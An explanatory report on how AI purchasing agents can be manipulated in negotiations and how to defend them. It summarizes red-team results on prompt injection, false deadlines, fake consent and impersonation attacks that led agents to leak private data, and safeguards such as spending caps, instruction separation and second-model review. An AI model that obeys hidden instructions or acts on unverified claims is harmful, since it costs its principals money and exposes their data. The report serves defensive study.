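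In a February 2026 concept paper on the identity and authorization of software and AI agents, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked how organizations should identify agents, control what they are allowed to do, and trace their actions back to the people who authorized them. These questions concern authority and records. An agent can prove that the workshop authorized it to spend up to a certain amount without revealing which model writes its messages.

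The case for disclosing the model itself is strongest after something has gone wrong. If many purchasing agents fall for the same false deadline, investigators need to know each agent's model and exact version to find out whether the agents share a weakness. They also need to know the harness, which can cause a failure by itself. But they can get this information from records, so a purchasing agent does not need to disclose it to the supplier's agent during the negotiation.

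An identifier can reveal more than its designers intend. If every agent on the same model carried the same code, the code would be as useful to an attacker as the model's name. Giving each agent its own permanent code avoids this but lets suppliers build a record of what has worked on that agent. A new code for each transaction, which a court or marketplace could trace to the workshop, would reveal less.

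### Showing capabilities instead of names

Del Giudice and colleagues propose a compromise for groups of agents. The orchestrator, the software that assigns work to the agents, records which model each one runs on. This record is needed to send tasks to suitable models, find faults and hold someone accountable. Each agent sees only the others' abilities that are relevant to the task.

The workshop might state in such a description that its purchasing agent can read spreadsheets, writes in German and English, and may sign contracts within limits the owner sets. An honest supplier would then have most of what it needs to prepare a readable quotation. It would lose only the ability to tailor the quotation to habits specific to the agent's model.

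The researchers did not test this design. In their experiments, groups split along meaningless colours, so they might also split along a shared capability. Agents labelled "good at mathematics" could vote together, as the teal ones did. Giving each agent its own description might avoid this, but detailed descriptions could reveal the model if only one on the market accepts a particular file type or a document of a certain length. Classifiers could also still identify the model from the agent's messages.

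Within a company, the orchestrator can keep the record of which model each agent runs on, but the workshop and its supplier have no common operator to do this. A marketplace could hold the information and release it only in a dispute. But it would then know the model behind every buyer's agent, and Affonso's simulation suggests that a shopping platform can profit from buyers' weaknesses more readily than sellers can. A company with no stake in the sales would be a safer record-keeper.

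### What else to withhold

The supplier may gain less from learning the model's name than from learning that the owner will pay up to €52 a sheet. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) examines how much agents should learn about each other's valuations. The study varied what the agents knew about values and costs but kept the models and market rules the same, so it didn't test the effect of model names.

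In the main experiments, each of ten models dealt with copies of itself. In one market, two agents traded two kinds of goods, and each knew its own values for them. Under coarse disclosure, each agent also learned which kind the other preferred, and under full disclosure it learned the other's exact values. Full disclosure lowered the gains from trade for GPT-6 Sol from 98% of the possible maximum to 91%, but raised them for Claude Sonnet 5 from 72% to 86%.

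More information can help agents find a good exchange, but it also lets them see how much they can demand. When the second agent had more room to take a larger share, full disclosure led GPT-6 Sol to make more counteroffers that benefited itself but reduced the combined total. The number of these counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. Sonnet 5 also made such counteroffers, but it found better trades that more than made up for them.

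The researchers also had a buyer and a seller bargain over the price of one item. If the buyer's maximum is *v*, the seller's cost is *c* and the agreed price is *p*, the score for the deal was

4 × (*v* − *p*) × (*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)².

The score is 1 when the two sides share the gain equally, and 0 when one side gets all of it or they fail to agree. If the timber supplier will accept no less than €42 and the workshop will pay no more than €52, a price of €46 scores 0.96 and a price of €51 scores 0.36.

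Under coarse disclosure, the agents learned only whether a mutually beneficial price existed. Full disclosure, in which they learned the exact values, raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 in negotiations of up to six messages, but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. Under full disclosure, Grok's agents always reached agreement, up from 80%, but whoever made the first offer took most of the gain. Sellers got 98.7% of it when they went first and 17.4% when the buyer did.

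Full disclosure did the most damage in auctions, where three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without discussion. Buyers who knew the sellers' costs tended to bid lower, and sellers who knew the buyers' values asked for more, so many worthwhile sales fell through. The gains from trade fell from 95% to 64% of the maximum with Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97% to 62% with Grok 4.7.

These comparisons mostly gave both sides the same kind of information, so they do not show what happens if only the supplier learns the workshop's ceiling, which would worry the owner more. They do suggest that agents can often make deals without exact figures, at least when the choice is simple. When the researchers increased the number of goods from two to ten, full disclosure improved the results for nine of the ten models, because good exchanges were harder to find.

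Erdogan and colleagues also tested a mediator that used both agents' exact valuations without revealing them to the other side. It proposed exchanges that would maximize the total gain, and either agent could refuse them. The mediator came close to the best possible result in markets where direct negotiation had gone better with coarse information. A workshop and a timber supplier could use such a mediator only if both trusted it with their limits and reported them truthfully, but each would have a reason to misreport them. The supplier could claim that it cannot sell below €48, just as its agent claimed to have another customer at noon.

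## Defences that do not depend on secrecy

Other defences still work once the supplier knows which model the workshop's agent runs on. The workshop can choose a model that is harder to manipulate, limit what the agent can do, make the agent check suppliers' claims, and have a second model review the deal. Unlike hiding the model, these measures could also save some of the €800 the workshop would lose to ordinary sales tricks.

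### Training the weakness away

Targeted manipulation depends on models having different weaknesses and on attackers knowing what they are. A developer that trains a weakness away protects all its customers at once from attacks that use it. The clearest figures on this concern prompt injection and come from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models.

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, a program that automatically attacks them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of injections hidden in outside material, up from 96.23%. At those rates, about 2 of every 1,000 injections would succeed, down from 38. But the test attacks also came from GPT-Red, so Astra may do worse against attacks unlike GPT-Red's.

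Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes an outside test for which Gray Swan, which runs the public attack competitions, selected 1,804 successful attacks that also worked well on other models. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. A year earlier, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a 33.6% success rate with ten attempts against the most resistant model at the time. The attacks have changed since, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

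The 1.0% mainly measures resistance to generic attacks. Anthropic left out models that competitors had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than the rest. A supplier that practises on the workshop's own model could therefore expect to succeed more often than that.

Anthropic also reports tests with more determined attackers. In the coding and computer-use tests, Gray Swan's attacking program practised on the scenarios it later faced. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1. The added safeguards are programs that inspect what the agent reads and flag apparent injections. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

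| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts without safeguards | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success despite safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistic because real attackers don't know the exact task and each failure raises their risk of detection. Still, robustness figures depend on who is attacking. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had failed in all 200 attempts. By September, the stronger attacker succeeded in 91% of attempts against the newer Opus 5 without safeguards.

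Which model is safest also depends on the safeguards around it. Without safeguards, the stronger attacker succeeded 19% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 57% of the time against Fable 5.1. With safeguards, the rates were 16% and 13%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describe the newer versions that both companies released in November.

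All these tests concern instructions, but the false deadline in the plywood case is not an instruction. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that this difference can matter a great deal. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three similar-looking versions of a web page. The model checked other sources first when the page told it to do something, but accepted a false claim when the page stated it as fact. This was a small comparison with one older model, but it suggests that a model can become very good at resisting injections and still believe a false deadline like the one in the plywood case.

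Anthropic's behavioural tests support the same conclusion. The model behind Fable 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it could not verify. Anthropic notes that these tests include relatively few situations with several agents.

### Limits outside the model

A principal can also limit how much it loses when its agent is manipulated. The limits have to be in software that the model cannot change, because a false story that misleads the model may also persuade it to make an exception. If the workshop's bank refuses any payment above €20,800, the price of 400 sheets at the €52 ceiling, no message from the supplier can raise that limit.

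A price cap limits the damage even when the manipulation goes undetected. If honest bargaining would end at €46, a cap of €52 still lets the supplier overcharge the workshop by up to €2,400. A cap of €48 reduces this to €800, but the agent can't buy anything when the market price rises above €48.

A rule that requires evidence would protect the workshop better. The harness could block signing until it has two competing quotes, and refer the contract to the owner if the price is more than 3% above the lower quote. The false deadline could then not force a signature, even if the model treated it as real. But some deadlines are real. Suppose that missing the stock would cost the workshop €3,000, while giving in to a bluff would cost €2,000. Waiting is then better if fewer than 40% of such deadlines are real.

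Approval steps are most useful before actions that the principal can't reverse, such as sending private records. Since a manipulated agent may describe a bad deal as a good one, the harness should independently collect facts such as competing quotes and the last price paid, and show them to the principal. A company that takes two minutes to approve each of 1,000 orders a year will spend about 33 hours on approvals. It can save time by reviewing only orders with new suppliers or unusual prices, but small overcharges will then get through.

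The evidence for outside limits is mixed. In Anthropic's browser test, no attack on Fable 5.1 got past the combination of injection detection and action blocking, but one attack on the older Fable 5 did. The 110 scenarios tested for Fable 5.1 are too few to rule out a vulnerability rate of almost 3% in such scenarios, and Anthropic had developed the attacks against an older model, not against these safeguards. A purchase at €51 would also not look dangerous, so action blocking might not stop it.

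Wei and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 in NemoClaw, a version of the OpenClaw harness that restricts network connections and access to files. Attacks succeeded 45.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% in ordinary OpenClaw, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The restrictions probably didn't help because many of the attacks worked through actions the agent was allowed to take. For example, an attack could succeed by getting a false value into an email draft, which a network filter cannot detect.

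Their results also show which limits a particular model needs most. Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded passwords or destroyed data, but it leaked other information in 65% of the cases designed to test this. For such a model, restricting access to data matters more than blocking deletions. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) mention an earlier proposal by Bagdasarian and colleagues in which a separate agent releases only the data that a task requires. The workshop could apply the same idea to its €52 ceiling. The harness would store the figure and reject any higher offer without giving the number to the purchasing agent, which then couldn't reveal it.

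### Separating instructions from the supplier's text

Some designs address the cause of prompt injection by keeping the supplier's text away from the model that decides what to do. Debenedetti and colleagues described a well-known one, CaMeL, in 2025. For the workshop, a design of this kind could work as follows:

1. A planning model reads only the owner's instructions and writes a short program. The program asks three suppliers for quotes, discards any with a late delivery date, and picks the cheapest at €52 or less.
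2. A reading model receives the suppliers' messages. It has no tools and can only fill in fields such as price, quantity and delivery date.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. It can then block a payment to an account number that appeared only in a supplier's message.

Suppose the price list contains a hidden instruction to disregard the budget. The reading model may follow it, but it can only enter a wrong value in one of its fields. The supplier's text cannot add a step to the program, even if the supplier knows which model reads the list and how to fool it.

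This protection makes the workshop's agent less flexible. Haggling means reacting to what the other side writes, and a program written before the first message can react only in the ways the planning model built into it. If the owner wants the agent to take deadlines into account, the program needs a field for them, and the supplier can enter a false one. Separation therefore protects against hidden commands much better than against false facts. Sonnet 4.6 had the same weakness in the tests by Wei and colleagues, so using such a model in this design would still not solve the problem of the false deadline.

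### Checking identities and claims

An attacker gains less from knowing what a model tends to believe if the agent has to confirm a claim before acting on it. Zhang and Yang developed checks of this kind by letting attacking and defending agents improve against each other in a simulation. A defending agent held someone's private information, and an attacking agent tried to obtain it by email and messaging. Another language model studied the conversations, rewrote the attacker's instructions to obtain more, then rewrote the defender's instructions to stop the new attacks, and repeated the cycle. The agents in the main experiment ran on GPT-4.1-mini.

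The researchers measured leak velocity, which is 100% if the defender reveals everything in its first action, lower if it leaks information later, and 0% if it leaks nothing. This is not the share of conversations with a leak. The table shows how leak velocity changed in the five scenarios used to develop the instructions and in 100 others.

| Attack | Defence | Five development scenarios | 100 other scenarios |
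|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | General instruction to protect privacy | 3.4% | 31.2% |
| Fake consent and false urgency | General instruction to protect privacy | 76.0% | 49.4% |
| Fake consent and false urgency | Explicit consent from the person concerned | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Impersonating that person | Explicit consent from the person concerned | 42.2% | 32.4% |
| Impersonating that person | Step-by-step identity checks | 7.1% | 4.9% |

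The five development scenarios start low because Zhang and Yang chose scenarios where a direct request obtained little. For the impersonation attacks on the other scenarios, the table shows results for the more effective of two ways of adapting the attack.

The attacker sent a message of consent in the other person's name from its own email account, a crude impersonation that Zhang and Yang think would never fool a human user. The final defence made the agent verify the sender at every step and contact the person directly if necessary. The researchers then found it hard to develop another attack that increased the leaks. They also tried the impersonation on GPT-5.1 in the ChatGPT Atlas browser, with a real Outlook account but without the new defence, and it worked in three of five trials.

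These identity checks are still only instructions to a model, and weaker models follow them less reliably. Against the impersonation attack, replacing the consent rule with identity checks reduced leak velocity from 6.8% to zero for GPT-4.1, but only from 17.1% to 16.1% for the small GPT-4.1-nano. A harness that compares the sender's address with a stored list would not depend on the model following instructions. The identity checks also take time, and strict ones may delay legitimate requests.

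For the workshop, identity checks would stop a stranger who poses as the owner, but not a genuine supplier that invents a rival customer. To check that claim, the agent could ask the supplier to confirm the other customer's offer in the written contract. An honest supplier would lose little by agreeing, and if the supplier lied, the workshop would have evidence to use in court.

### Using a second model as a check

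The workshop could also have a second, different model approve each contract. The supplier would then need a trick that works on both models, so knowing which one writes the messages would be less useful. Suppose a trick fools each model 30% of the time. It would fool both 9% of the time if their failures are independent, but still 30% of the time if they always fail together.

Zhang and Yang's results suggest that the true figure often lies in between. Under the consent rule, the impersonation attack developed against GPT-4.1-mini had a leak velocity of 42.2% on that model and between 6.8% and 17.1% on five others. But these tests attacked the other models directly and did not have them check another model's work.

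The main objection to having a second model check the first is that models share many weaknesses. The second model might approve a hasty purchase because it too tends to accept the first proposal it receives. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks that had beaten the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, often worked on the others, but attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. The more robust model should therefore do the checking.

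A second model helps only if it can veto the action. In Anthropic's coding tests, another classifier handed many of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answered in its place. The stronger attacker's successes all came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The two models may have received requests of different difficulty, but the arithmetic is general. If a share *f* of requests goes to a substitute, and attacks succeed at rate *a* on the main model and *b* on the substitute, the overall rate is

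(1 − *f*) × *a* + *f* × *b*.

A weak substitute raises this figure. When both models must approve the same action, the rate can't exceed the smaller of *a* and *b*.

The checking model also needs different information. If it reads the same messages, it is no better able to detect that the rival customer is invented. It would do better with only the owner's instructions, the proposed contract and a few independent quotes, because the supplier would then have no opportunity to influence it. Such a check requires at least one more model call per contract and produces some false alarms.

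### Who can adopt which measure

A company can build some of these defences into its own harness, while an individual mostly has to take what a service provider offers.

| Measure | What a company can do | What an individual can do | What a service provider has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| More robust model | Test several models against simulated suppliers | Compare published results | Tests of the whole product, including substitute models |
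| Spending limits | Set them at the bank and in the harness | Use a card with a low limit | Limits that the model can't change |
| Approval steps | Refer unusual orders to an employee | Require approval for anything irreversible | Approval requests that show independent facts |
| Separation of instructions and outside text | Build it for routine purchases | Little without a provider | A harness designed for it |
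| Identity checks | Keep a list of verified suppliers and staff | Confirm important requests by phone | Reliable information about who sent each message |
| Second model | Use another developer's model with a veto | Show the offer to a different chatbot | Automatic review, and the name of the reviewing model |

The provider's role matters most when customers cannot see which model they are using. Someone who chooses Fable 5.1 for its robustness may sometimes get an answer from Opus 4.8, and would know only if the provider disclosed it. Anthropic's September card was the company's first to include such substitutions in its prompt-injection results.

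A workshop with twelve employees is unlikely to build a harness that separates instructions from suppliers' text, or to run its own attack tests. But it can ask its bank for a payment limit and require two competing quotes before its agent signs anything. Getting the quotes takes a few messages per order, and if other suppliers were charging about €46, the owner would have seen that €51 was too much.
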